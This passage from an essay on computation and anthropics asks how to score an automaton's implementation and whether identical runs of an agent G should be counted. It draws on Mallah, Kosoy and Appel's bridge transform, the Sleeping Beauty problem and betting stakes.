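The faulty three-cell chip, whose lamp cell always goes to 0, gets four of its eight transitions right, so it scores 0.5 if we weight them equally. But a chip that sets its lamp at random also scores 0.5, so this score isn't evidence of even a partial run. If we score the cells separately, the faulty chip gets 20 of 24 values right, or 83%. If we give all the weight to the state 000, where the chip stays, it scores 1. The score therefore needs a baseline and a justified choice of weights. It also depends on the mapping,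 since a sufficiently flexible mapping can give even an untrained neural network a high score.

A high score doesn't make a long run likely to be free of errors. Suppose a processor makes one random error per billion steps. Its score for single steps is 0.999999999, but the chance that it completes a billion steps without an error is about 37%. A system with a low score can also get a run right by luck, as a lamp cell that flips a coin has one chance in 1,024 of being right ten times in a row. Mallah says that switches that act at random don't implement an automaton even if they happen to match it for a while. The score is consistent with this, because it averages over what the switches might have done.

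Mallah says that a machine that would fail on some inputs fully implements a different but related automaton, rather than implementing the original to a degree. If a computer works only when nobody is shooting at it, he includes the absence of bullets in the mapping. This keeps implementation a matter of yes or no, but a reasoner then has to decide which related automata are close enough to count as itself. Scoring how closely they match doesn't settle this either. A program that matches G on 99% of transitions may still make a different choice in the decision that matters, and the formula gives no reason to think that G has a 99% share in what happens to that program.

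### Why the bridge transform doesn't count

The bridge transform represents what a world runs as a set α of the computational universes that physics does not rule out. Suppose two reliable lamps both show G's output on input 1, and both are lit. The first lamp rules out every behaviour in which G outputs 0 on that input. The second rules out the same behaviours, so α is the same with two lamps as with one. In general, if each lamp alone restricts α to the set *S*, both together restrict it to *S* ∩ *S* = *S*.

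A second run can still make it more certain that the output is realised, as extra flashes did for the partly reliable lamp. But however many runs we add, the upper probability that the output is unrealised can only fall towards zero, so it doesn't give us a count of the runs.

Kosoy defends this as deliberate. She told Filan that the number of copies isn't well defined, because if it were, we would have to say whether a computer with thicker wires runs more copies of an AI. The theory does distinguish copies that see different things, because it keeps their histories separate. We could therefore make ten copies of G distinguishable by showing each a different serial number.

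The thick wires show that the boundary between one run and two is vague, but not that the number of runs is never definite. It can be hard to say whether a ridge has one peak or two, yet the Alps certainly have more than one mountain. Kosoy's position is easier to defend as a choice about what an agent should care about.

Strangely, this choice can make an agent indifferent between a guess that is right for most of its copies and one that is right for only a few. Suppose ten copies of G each guess what their sensor will read, then look and act once more. Nine sensors will read 1 and one will read 0, and a wrong guess loses a point. All ten copies have the same history when they guess, so they all make the same guess. An agent that counts copies would guess 1. But Kosoy and Appel's selfish agent takes the loss of its best-off copy, and whichever guess G makes, at least one copy is right and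 loses nothing, so G is indifferent. If there were only one copy, and its sensor had a 90% chance of reading 1, G would guess 1.

An infinite universe makes the problem worse. If matter takes on random arrangements in enough places, every finite history of G will happen somewhere by accident. An agent that counts runs can give these accidents very little weight, because they are extremely rare compared with ordinary runs. It still needs a way to compare infinite numbers, and Mallah suggests counting inside a box and letting the box grow. A selfish agent that doesn't count would give one accident as much weight as a trillion ordinary runs. It would expect to experience every history whatever it did, so the hypothesis of an infinite universe would give it little or no guidance, and in practice it would act as if the universe were small.

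### Which uses need a count?

G can rule out a world that never runs G on the input it has received, even without a count of instances. But if a world runs G on several inputs, G needs some kind of weighting to predict which one comes next.

The total stakes of a bet depend on how many times the bet takes place. *Double-thick transistors and other subjective phenomena* argues that a double-thick computer differs from two separate computers because the experimenter offers it one bet instead of two. Splitting a processor doubles the stakes if each half has its own button and its own prize, but doesn't change them if both halves control a single button. G can read the stakes from a hypothesis about the payments without deciding how many runs there are.

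The Sleeping Beauty problem is similar. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and erase her memory of the first waking. People who count wakings say that when she wakes, she should give heads a probability of 1/3, while others say 1/2. If she wins a dollar for each correct guess, always guessing tails earns her $1 on average and always guessing heads earns 50 cents. If the experimenters pay for only one guess per toss, either guess earns 50 cents on average. She can calculate these averages without choosing between the two probabilities.

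If she wants a probability for its own sake, she has to decide how repeated wakings count. *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (Barlow, 2025) describes such problems in standard probability theory, so that the competing approaches can be compared precisely. Barlow suggests that ordinary statistics implicitly assumes an observer who exists before the experiment begins, whereas in these problems the result determines how many observers there are.

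If duplication is true, an agent that wants to reduce the total amount of pain needs to count instances of a computation. Kosoy and Appel's theory allows this in some cases. Their agent can care about the number of gliders in the Game of Life, because a single history of the game can contain many gliders. Similarly, designers could give it a model of a society in which two people have identical experiences, and a loss function that counts both. But if two disconnected worlds had exactly the same history, the agent would count that history only once.
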